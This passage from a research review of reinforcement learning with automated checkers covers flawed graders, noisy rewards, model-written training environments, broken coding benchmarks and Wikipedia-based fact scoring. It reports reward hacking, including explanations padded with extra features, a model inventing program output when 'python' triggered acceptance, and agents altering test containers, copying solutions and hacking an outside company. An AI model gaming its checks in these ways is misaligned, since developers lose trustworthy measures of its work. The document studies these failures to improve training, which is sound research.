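and subtracts penalties for a wrong decision or excessive length.

Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites those three and five others. Recall is 1, but precision is 3/8, so F1 is about 0.55. Citing only the three would give an F1 of 1.

The researchers then built flawed checkers, each with one defect that real checkers might have. The sufficiency checker tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Citing all eight features is enough, so the padded explanation gets full marks. A recall-only checker has the same flaw because it uses R and ignores P. The outcome-only checker scores only the stated decision. Another checker uses an outdated rulebook with one rule missing, and others randomly misread which features the explanation cites.

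### Selection error

Before training on a checker, Arunkumar and colleagues measured its selection error, the probability that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, counting each tie as half an error. They wrote test explanations of known quality for 60 situations and compared pairs whose true scores differed. The selection error is 0 for a perfect checker and 0.5 for one that can't distinguish better explanations from worse ones.

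This measure suits GRPO because taking the same amount off every score changes neither the selection error nor the advantages. An otherwise perfect checker that takes 0.2 off every score still has a selection error of 0. If answers are either right or wrong and the checker returns only 1 or 0, the selection error is half the sum of the false-accept and false-reject rates. The earlier example, with rates of 10% and 20%, would give 0.15. The sum doesn't show which rate is higher, so the researchers also recorded whether each checker's scores were too high or too low on average.

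They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps with each checker, using the exact score only to monitor the result. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on 96 test episodes from rulebooks not used in training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
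| Outdated rulebook | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Random misreading, 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random misreading, 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random misreading, 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Training on the exact score raised mean true quality to 0.871. In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the checker's score ended at 0.940 but true quality had fallen to 0.667, which is reward hacking in the stricter sense. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, while the explanations became slightly shorter, so a limit on length would not have stopped the padding.

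The outcome-only checker had the worst selection error but harmed the model less, because it soon stopped providing a training signal. Nearly every sampled explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight answers in a group earned 1 and their advantages were zero. The final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score, although the checker's own score was 1.000.

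Both properties can be measured before a full training run. The damage was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps in which rewards differed, and checkers that scored too generously did more damage per unit of error than those that scored too harshly. A language model used as a checker fitted this pattern. Its selection error was only 0.090, and in a single run, training with it reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact score. The researchers had informally expected the model being trained to exploit this checker, because it scored that model's first explanations generously.

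### The outdated rulebook

An outdated reference is usually hard to study because its errors emerge only gradually. Here the researchers could delete a rule and count every decision that changed. Deleting one of the eight rules in the audited rulebook changed 10.1% of the 124,416 decisions, and deleting the least important rule changed 2.3%. A developer with only the outdated copy could not detect these changes.

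Even so, training with a rule missing did no measurable harm. The missing rule changed the scores, but the low selection errors show that it seldom reversed the order of two explanations. This is reassuring for a checker that grades explanations, because padding usually counts as padding with or without the missing rule. The result doesn't extend to questions about a fact that has changed, such as who is prime minister, because the outdated reference ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

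### How far the access-rule results hold

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several training settings. In all ten repeat runs, the sufficiency checker produced a lower true score than the exact checker, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. But the difference was only 0.017 to 0.096, down from 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for the drop, such as numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for it. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size. No model had more than 4 billion parameters.

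A test on real policies also showed a weakness in the exact score. A program can compute exactly which features matter, but people still choose the formula that turns them into a score. The researchers translated 14 public access policies into the same form and tested their trained models on the ones they had held out. The model trained with the sufficiency checker still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest F1, 0.779, because citing almost everything scored well on these policies.

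### How much error training can tolerate

These results seem to conflict with evidence that models can train well despite bad checkers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short programs, with three tests for each problem. They corrupted the test results during training but used the correct ones for evaluation. In their main experiment, they chose a share of the groups at random and reversed every pass or fail result in them. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.890 with clean rewards. With up to 20% of groups reversed, its average stayed within 1 percentage point of that score. It was about 2 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%.

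The advantages explain why corrupting so many rewards had so little effect. In the film example, each right answer had an advantage of +1.29. Reversing all eight rewards changes that to −1.29. If this happens 20% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 1.29, or about +0.77. The signal is 40% weaker but still favors right answers. Because the program draws new errors each time, the bad updates also tend to cancel out.

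Plesner and colleagues claim less than later papers that cite this study as evidence that RLVR tolerates up to 15% noise. At 20% noise, their 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Corrupting individual answers appeared to do more harm than corrupting whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the same model finished at 0.852 or 0.863, depending on the method, compared with 0.884 for clean training. Plesner and colleagues also state that their artificial errors don't represent a checker with persistent blind spots. When they used a small language model as the checker, the trained model peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the checker gave it rose.

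Egashira and colleagues studied such blind spots by training models on sums of decimal numbers from Reasoning Gym and adding specific faults to an otherwise perfect checker. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with the clean checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

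The two words had different effects because the models learned the behaviour that usually goes with each word. With "Certainly", the model added a cheerful opening and mostly kept doing the arithmetic properly. With "python", it wrote a program it could not run, then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantages that a perfect checker would give to all answers containing a trigger. A positive average means that these answers are better than usual. Common triggers tended to stall progress when their average was positive and led to collapse when it was negative. Rare triggers with a negative average usually disappeared before the model learned to exploit them.

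Another experiment shows why a checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to training results. Egashira and colleagues compared checkers that allowed errors on both sides of the correct sum (for example, accepting 90 to 110 when the answer is 100) with checkers that allowed errors on only one side (such as 100 to 110). The one-sided checkers accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse results, probably because they pushed the model consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

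Much of the disagreement comes from studying different kinds of errors. The main experiment by Plesner and colleagues used random errors, which a model can't learn to trigger, while Egashira and colleagues used systematic ones, which it can. The padding in the access-rule study and the lists in the train puzzles exploit systematic errors.

Random error can still be harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that one Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of questions. An error rate also depends on what is being counted. In the access-rule study, a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features corrupts about 80% of explanations, and both models trained this way ended up worse than they began.

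Models do not exploit every systematic error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on a public set of programming tests, with about three tests per problem, and on a stricter set with about 105. The weaker tests accept the same wrong programs every time. They inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. The share of wrong programs among accepted ones didn't grow during training, and untrained models were already writing the same kinds of wrong program. This is probably because each weak test accepts a different mistake, so no single trick would earn rewards across many problems. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

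### Whether false accepts or false rejects do more harm

Distinguishing random from systematic errors doesn't settle whether false rejects or false accepts are worse. Arunkumar and colleagues cite Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026), who added random errors to GSM8K's school word problems and found false rejects more damaging. Gupta and Joshi cite programming experiments by Rad and colleagues in which false accepts were more damaging. With equally informative checkers, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8% for clean training.

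The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. Rad and colleagues' formula for the training signal divides the gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on how often the model is right. Suppose one checker's only mistake is passing 30% of wrong answers, and another's only mistake is failing 30% of right answers. Both have a gap of 0.7. If the model answers 20% of questions correctly, the signal is about 1.41 with the first checker and 2.02 with the second, so false accepts do more harm. If it answers 80% correctly, the numbers swap and false rejects do more harm. GSM8K is usually much easier for models than the programming problems on which Rad and colleagues' model reached only about 20%. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment was designed to test it.

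When a checker's errors are systematic, the evidence suggests more clearly that false accepts do more harm than false rejects. Training rewards a model for triggering false accepts and avoiding false rejects, so false accepts become more common and false rejects less common. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a checker that rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. False rejects do lasting damage when the model can't avoid them, for example when a checker rejects every answer on a particular subject.

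An exact checker that is impractical to run on every answer can still help if developers use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the stalls, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger after their accuracy recovered, because they had learned to combine it with correct work.

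## Environments and checkers written by language models

Libraries written by hand, such as RLVE-Gym, hold at most a few hundred environments. Laboratories want many more, especially to train agents, language models that carry out a task by calling software tools over many steps. An environment for training an agent to handle travel bookings needs a database of flights, tools for searching and changing it, a customer's request and a checker. Developers now use language models to write all of these.

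### How DeepSeek generates environments

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its process in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), the report on its model of that name. DeepSeek gave an agent a category of task, such as planning a trip, along with a command line and a search tool. The agent then worked through these steps:

1. Find or generate relevant data, such as lists of hotels and restaurants, and store them in a database.
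2. Write tools for using the data, such as a function that returns all hotels in a city.
3. Propose a simple task and write two more functions, one that solves it and one that checks a solution. The solving function may call the tools but can't read the database directly, which shows that the tools are enough to solve the task.
4. Run the solution through the checker. If it fails, rewrite either function until it passes.
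5. Make the task harder in stages, updating both functions each time and adding tools if necessary.

DeepSeek then trained its model on the results and kept only the tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, about 5% of the agent tasks used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. The other tasks used real tools, mostly for web search and programming.

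In the published example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The second day's budget depends on the hotel. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, both restaurants must have at least four stars and cost less than 350 yuan together, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. The model has to search many combinations, while the checker only looks up the items in one plan and compares a few numbers.

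The tasks were hard even for the model that wrote them, which solved 12% of a random sample of 50 on its first attempt. GPT-5 solved 62%. The model starts from a simple task and keeps a working solution as it adds conditions, so it can write tasks that it usually fails to solve.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the tasks were useful by training a model only on them, starting from a version that had not yet had reinforcement learning. They report substantial gains on three tool-use benchmarks, τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, but show them in a chart without stating the figures. A model trained only on programming and search tasks did not improve on these benchmarks. The experiment is good evidence that models learn something general from the generated tasks, but it doesn't measure how often the tasks' checkers are wrong.

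Outsiders can't measure this either, because DeepSeek released neither the environments nor the program that generates them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Agent World Model*, and they built an open alternative. Starting from 100 popular domain names, GPT-5 wrote 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks, for about $57 per 100 environments. It wrote the tasks first, then a database that could support them, the tools and the checking code.

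Training on 526 of these environments raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of calling software functions, and from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench. EnvScaler, a similar system with 191 environments, produced a higher τ²-bench score of 39.4% but lowered the BFCLv3 score to 36.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler started from existing tasks that may overlap with τ²-bench.

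### Checking a booking by the final state of the database

DeepSeek's trip checker examines the plan an agent submits. When the task is to change data in a database, the checker can examine the database instead. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), the checker is a function that takes the database from before and after the agent's work, plus any written answer, and returns pass or fail.

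Suppose a customer named Ruiz asks an agent to move her from her 3 May flight to the cheapest available flight on 5 May and refund the difference. Flight 352 costs €120 but is full, so the right choice is flight 366 at €135.

| Record | Before | After a correct change |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz's booking | Flight 210, 3 May, €180 | Flight 366, 5 May, €135 |
| Refund to Ruiz | None | €45 |
| Free seats on flight 210 | 0 | 1 |
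| Free seats on flight 366 | 4 | 3 |
| Free seats on flight 352 | 0 | 0 |

If the database ends up in this state, the agent changed the booking. The checker therefore rejects an agent that only writes "your flight has been changed" but accepts one that calls the tools in an unusual order. It should also compare the other records, or it will accept an agent that cancels another passenger's booking as well. But if it requires every record to match exactly, it may reject an agent that added a harmless note to Ruiz's file.

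The final state doesn't show whether the agent asked Ruiz to confirm the new time, told her the right departure time or read other customers' records. A checker can search the conversation for some of this, but the conversation is weaker evidence than the final state. In *Veritas*, a study of model-written checkers, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a banking task in which the agent must verify a customer's identity. They deleted the agent's call that records the verification and left the conversation unchanged. One model-written checker still passed the attempt because the customer had mentioned her date of birth. Another rejected the attempt because the database record was missing.

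A database check is least informative when the right outcome is no change. If Ruiz's ticket can't be exchanged, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhang and colleagues found 24 such tasks among 146 airline and banking tasks in the human-built benchmark τ²-bench. In 23 of them, the database check alone determined the score, so doing nothing earned full marks. In another 33 tasks, the checker rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong value.

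Wang and colleagues combine the database check with a language model. Their code reports what changed in the database, and GPT-5 uses this report and the agent's actions to decide the reward. This helps when the environment fails, for example by not saving a change that the agent made correctly. Trained with this combined checker, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 on BFCLv3, as reported above, compared with 60.0 when code alone set the reward and 55.5 when a language model judged without the database evidence. The reward can vary, however, because it depends partly on a model's judgment. When GPT-5.1 judged each of 100 attempts five times, its verdicts were inconsistent for 9.2% of them.

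### Filters for code that nobody has read

A person who writes a Sudoku checker knows the rules and can read the code to see whether it follows them. In a system like DeepSeek's, people write the instructions and filters, and a model writes the individual checkers. Developers trust a checker because it passed the filters, so they need to know which errors each filter can catch.

Running the reference solution catches tasks that are impossible and checkers that crash or reject the intended answer. Model-written checkers appear to fail mainly by rejecting correct work. Zhang and colleagues had a model write checkers for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, without showing it any solutions. Checkers written with their proposed method accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions, although they rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing.

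However, a checker that accepts everything will also accept the reference solution. DeepSeek's agent may rewrite either function when they disagree, so it can resolve the disagreement by loosening the checker. The agent can also build the same misreading into both functions. In the Hangzhou task, the restaurant must have at least four stars if the hotel costs 500 to 800 yuan, but only 3.2 if it costs 200 to 500. A hotel at exactly 500 yuan falls in both ranges. If the agent applies the stricter condition in both functions, its solution will pass, but a model that reasonably reads the request the other way may fail.

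Discarding tasks that the model never solves removes many broken ones, along with some that are only hard. With 100 attempts per task, this filter would discard about 37% of the tasks that the model solves 1% of the time. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), GPT-5 found no valid solution to 72 of 555 automatically verified research tasks in up to 256 attempts. Those tasks could be faulty or just too difficult. *ProbeAgent* (2026) examined nine environments that every tested agent had failed, and all nine accepted their reference solutions.

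This filter may also favour lenient checkers. Suppose 100 tasks are too hard for the model, but the checkers for ten of them have loopholes that it sometimes finds. The filter keeps those ten and discards the other 90.

Developers can also ask several models to solve a task independently and keep the task if their answers agree. This can catch a wrong reference answer, but models with similar training may make the same mistake, and models agree least on the hardest tasks. DeepSeek does nearly the reverse for its 50,275 search questions. One agent writes a question and answer from web pages, several others try to answer the question, and another checks all the answers by searching. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the original answer is right and all the others are wrong. This selects hard questions, but the other agents' answers would also differ from the original if the original were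 wrong, so the filter relies heavily on the checking agent.

Human audits are more independent but usually small. In *SCALECUA* (2026), experts reviewed ten attempts from each type of application for false accepts and false rejects. The audit in *ProbeAgent* covered 20 environments and found one wrong expected value. Six of the 20 had either a wrong value or an unclear output format, such as a checker that required exact spacing the instructions never mentioned. One error in 20 is consistent with a true rate of wrong values from about 0.1% to 25%.

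Zhang and colleagues test whether a checker accepts wrong work, which none of these filters does systematically. They run the checker on attempts whose correctness they already know. For the Ruiz task, these could include two attempts it should pass (the correct change, and the correct change with an extra search) and two it should fail (no change, and a booking on a more expensive flight). They also delete one of the checker's tests at a time to see whether the verdict on any attempt changes. If deleting the refund test changes no verdicts, the set of attempts needs one in which the agent forgets the refund.

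### How many tasks are faulty

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of tasks in unfiltered model-written web environments could be carried out within a set limit, and training worked better after the researchers verified the environments. Wang and colleagues asked two language models to look for bugs in 100 environments from each of two systems. Zhang and colleagues tested human-written checkers, including those of the programming benchmark DeepSWE, by removing part of each correct solution.

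| Tasks | Fault | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web environments | Agent can't complete the task within the limit | 51.4% |
| EnvScaler | Bugs block the task | 46.8–57.1% |
| Agent World Model | Bugs block the task | 11.5–14.0% |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | Database check accepts doing nothing or a near-miss | 39% |
| DeepSWE | Checker accepts an incomplete solution | 34% |

The first three rows concern environments written by models, and the last two concern checkers written by people. The rows measure different faults, so they don't show whether models or people make more mistakes. A blocked task mostly wastes computation, while a lenient checker can reward the wrong behaviour.

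### Tests taken from human code

Programming tasks seem to avoid the problem of model-written checkers, because software projects already contain tests written by people. DeepSeek built 24,667 such tasks from GitHub. Each has a description of a bug or missing feature, the human solution and the tests that came with it. DeepSeek kept a task only if the human solution made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

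SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems, uses the same kind of tests. OpenAI chose the 500 from 1,699 candidates after three experts had reviewed each one. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that an audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of 138 problems, or about 82. OpenAI chose these 138 because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 runs, and it did not audit the other 362, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems found in the audit are at least 16% of the 500.

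In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem was to write a tool that reads type annotations in Python code, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

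Running the reference solution can't catch either flaw, because the human solution already contains the expected name and all three repairs. Such tests also favour memory over skill, so training on these tasks would reward a model for recalling the original code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, OpenAI found. In one, the model drew on knowledge of a later software release in its reasoning to supply a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted.

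OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set, and human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445. An independent audit, described in the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The two estimates could both be right, because a solvable task can still be broken if its tests accept incomplete work.

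OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the tests' original purpose. Programmers write them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to make them accept every other valid solution.

### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands may be able to alter its checker or find the answer in its environment. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the official tests ran inside a container that the agent or its code could modify. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

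For the flight task, the developer can give the agent only the booking tools and run the checker elsewhere after the agent finishes, with a separate copy of the original database. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly recommends protecting test inputs and expected outputs from modification. Beam's developers also gave an agent a list of known reward hacks, told it to attack the checkers, and discarded every task it hacked.

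The environment's boundary with outside systems also matters. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organization METR, examines an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked an outside company, Hugging Face. But isolation doesn't fix a lenient checker. An agent with no access to the checker can still earn full marks on the 23 airline tasks by doing nothing.

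## Wikipedia as the judge of single claims

Several research groups have used Wikipedia as the curated source for facts that no rule or program can work out, such as when the architect Lúcio Costa was born.

An encyclopedia has no stored answer to check a free-form reply against, such as a biography, and a long reply is usually partly right and partly wrong. *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) addressed both problems, and later methods built on it.

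### Splitting an answer into claims

Their method splits an answer into atomic claims, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each one, and labels each claim as supported or not. The score is the supported share:

score = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose a model writes: "Lúcio Costa (1902–1988) was a Brazilian architect and urban planner. In 1936, at 29, he took on the Ministry of Education and Health in Rio de Janeiro, which he designed with Oscar Niemeyer. He later won the competition to plan Brasília. He was a keen chess player." A language model might split this passage into ten claims.

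| Claim | Passage retrieved | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Costa was born in 1902 | Article on Costa: born 27 February 1902 | Yes |
| Costa died in 1988 | Article on Costa: died 13 June 1998 | No |
| Costa was Brazilian | Article on Costa | Yes |
| Costa was an architect | Article on Costa | Yes |
| Costa was an urban planner | Article on Costa | Yes |
| Costa designed the ministry in Rio | Article on Costa | Yes |
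| Niemeyer worked on the ministry with him | Article on Costa | Yes |
| Costa was 29 in 1936 | Article on Niemeyer: Costa appointed "in 1936, at 29" | Yes |
| Costa won the competition to plan Brasília | Article on Costa | Yes |
| Costa was a keen chess player | Nothing relevant | No |

Eight of the ten claims are supported, so the answer scores 0.8. The wrong year of death and the chess claim lower the score equally, although the passages contradict only the year.

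A model's overall score is the average over only the questions it answers. ChatGPT scored 58%. Because human checking is expensive, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which came within 2% of the human result. They used it to score 6,500 answers from 13 models, which would have cost $26,000 with human checkers. The 2% figure is for a model's overall score, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Training rewards each answer separately, so a checker that is accurate on average can still give many answers the wrong reward.

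The score measures precision, the share of the model's claims that are supported, and doesn't count what the model left out. "Costa was an architect" would score a perfect 1, so a reward based on this score alone encourages a model to say less.

### Rewarding the claims inside the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. If only the final answer earns a reward, training also reinforces any invented facts that happened to precede a right answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, therefore apply the claim score to the reasoning. Their reward adds three parts:

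- **Format:** 1 if the reasoning and answer are in the required format, −1 if not.
- **Answer:** 2 if the final answer is right, 1 if the model declines to answer, −1 if it is wrong.
- **Claims:** the share of claims in the reasoning that the retrieved Wikipedia passages support.

A correctly formatted response with four of its five claims supported scores 3.8 if the final answer is right, 2.8 if the model says "I don't know" and 0.8 if the answer is wrong. The claim score can change the total by at most 1, while declining scores 2 more than a wrong answer. If the claim score is the same either way, a model should answer only if it is more than two-thirds sure.

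Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The table converts their percentages to numbers of questions. TruthRL, another method, rewards only the final answer, giving 1 if it is right, 0 if the model declines to answer and −1 if it is wrong.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
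|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| Full KnowRL reward | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| Format and answer parts only | 6 | 182 | 112 |
| Format and claim parts only | 6 | 242 | 52 |
| Format part only | 6 | 222 | 72 |
| Full reward, but −1 for declining | 3 | 236 | 61 |
| TruthRL | 4 | 183 | 113 |
| Supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 23 | 250 | 27 |

KnowRL reduced wrong answers from 78% to 58%, but the number of right answers stayed at five. The model improved only by declining to answer more often. That is still useful, since a model that knows so few of the answers should decline most questions.

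Checking the reasoning against Wikipedia seems to have contributed little to this. Adding the claim part to the format part increased wrong answers from 222 to 242, while adding it to the format and answer parts reduced them from 182 to 173. On a similar Chinese test, adding it to those two parts increased wrong answers from 41% to 58%. One likely reason is that a supported claim may not help answer the question. For example, a model that writes several true sentences about Costa and then guesses his mother's name gets a full score for its claims.

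The effect on reasoning is also unclear. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model's score fell from 40.9% to 36.9% in a single run, but its average over five runs with some randomness rose from 45.5% to 47.0%.

### Grading each sentence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, grade whole sentences of the reasoning. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not, and found that most of the errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. Their training questions come with the relevant Wikipedia passages, so the checker doesn't have to search. It gives each sentence 1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. Remarks such as "Wait" also usually get 0. The reward for a response is the average sentence score, plus 1 if the final answer is right.

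In ordinary GRPO, a true sentence loses probability if the response as a whole does badly. Li and Ng reverse the advantage for sentences whose score has the opposite sign. Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 and its four sentences score 1, 1, 0 and −1. Tokens in the first three sentences keep +1, but tokens in the fourth, contradicted sentence get −1. In a response with an advantage of −1, tokens in a supported sentence would get +1.

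Li and Ng trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 of these questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. They compared it with the untrained model on three tests of factual accuracy.

| Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 38.2% | 58.4% |
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0% | 83.0% |
| HalluQA | 39.5% | 52.0% |

These gains are large, but the untrained model is a weak baseline, because any reinforcement learning might have taught it to follow the tests' instructions. On HaluEval-QA, a model has to tell correct answers from false ones, so guessing should score about 50%. One reasoning model in the comparison scored 11.6%, which suggests the test partly measures whether a model gives a usable answer.

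A better baseline is ordinary GRPO on the same data, with a reward for only the final answer. Li and Ng's graphs show their method outperforming this baseline on HaluEval-QA and on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The method also did better than a version that added the sentence scores to the reward without reversing any advantages. Training with 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions produced worse results on HaluEval-QA than training with 2,000.

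### Searching Wikipedia before training

Checking claims during training is slow. An answer in one test needed about 52 searches to compute its FActScore. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do all the searching in advance. They call their design dual-fact alignment because it rewards a model both for including known facts and for avoiding false ones. Before training, they take four steps:

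1. Ask the untrained model each question eight times and split its answers into claims.
2. Retrieve ten passages for each claim from a fixed copy of Wikipedia dated 16 July 2025. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then labels the claim as supported, refuted or undecided.
3. Turn the supported claims for each question into a checklist, leaving out duplicates and minor details. For the 14-billion-parameter model, about 38 supported claims per question became a checklist of 11.
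4. Train a reward model on the supported and refuted claims, so that it can estimate whether a new claim is true without searching.

During training, one small model compares each answer with the checklist, and the reward model scores every claim in the answer. Suppose the checklist for Costa has ten facts, and an answer gets six right, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and its precision on the facts it mentions is 6/7, or 0.86. If the reward model gives the answer's claims an average of 0.80, the weights that Li and colleagues preferred give

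0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.76

Smaller terms cover writing quality, length and format. With several checks running in parallel, the factual part takes about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 seconds for FActScore. The preparation takes about 20 hours, but developers can reuse the results.

The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Precision and recall were measured on LongFact, a benchmark of questions that call for long answers. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 100%.

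| Reward used in training | FActScore | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 76.0% | 40.3% |
| FActScore | 57.6% | 78.0% | 40.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 75.7% | 65.2% |
| Dual-fact | 55.7% | 78.3% | 66.8% |

Training with the dual-fact reward produced answers with many more supported claims, without lowering precision. A simpler reward that combined FActScore with the number of claims achieved almost the same recall, but its precision was about 2 to 3 points lower and training was slower.

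In a separate experiment that started from the base model, the dual-fact reward raised FActScore from 46.8% to 61.2%, while training on FActScore itself raised it to 54.8%. Using only the reward model's score raised FActScore to 69.6%, but recall on another benchmark, LongWiki, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. The checklist prevents this drop in recall by rewarding the model for including facts.

Li and colleagues used the same Qwen checker and Wikipedia copy to prepare the rewards and calculate the FActScore results, so some of the gain may come from matching the checker's mistakes. A separate judge, GPT-4.1, rated the dual-fact model's LongFact answers better than the starting model's in 79.3% of comparisons. The method also can't teach a model new facts, because every fact on the checklist came from the model's own answers. Li and colleagues intended this, since they aim to make the model state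 facts it has already learned.

### When Wikipedia contradicts itself

According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), claim scoring assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, that every claim counts equally, and that statements in the source do not conflict or overlap. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, tested how often statements in Wikipedia conflict.

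Researchers at Stanford University built CLAIRE, a program in which a language model searches Wikipedia for passages that contradict a given fact. If two people share a name, CLAIRE looks for details that tell them apart, and it can also explain technical terms. Human reviewers then examine the evidence and decide whether the contradiction is real.

CLAIRE checked 700 random facts from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The researchers describe 3.3% as a minimum because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. It probably missed some, since in a separate test it would rate a contradicted fact as more suspicious than a consistent one only about 75% of the time.

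Wikipedia appears less reliable on some subjects than others. Semnani and colleagues report potential contradiction rates of 17.7% for history, 14.3% for society and social sciences, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. People confirmed only about half of the potential contradictions in the main sample, so the order of the subjects is more informative than the percentages.

Contradictions also affect datasets built from Wikipedia. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims that people have checked against Wikipedia's text and tables. Semnani and colleagues found that other parts of Wikipedia contradict 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. For example, one claim is that François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman, became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. One Wikipedia page supports this date, but a table of the dukes dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born.

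A model in training that writes "1515" earns the reward if the search returns the first page, but not if it returns only the table. A model that writes "1492" gets the opposite result. If the search regularly returns the table, training will teach the model the wrong date. Search programs also look for passages that resemble the claim, so a wrong claim may tend to retrieve the page that makes the same mistake. Retrieving ten passages makes it more likely that both dates appear, but the checker then has to choose between them.

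The score for Costa's biography has the same problem. The article on Niemeyer gives Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but his date of birth makes him 34. If the search had returned Costa's own article for that claim, the biography would have scored 0.7 instead of 0.8.

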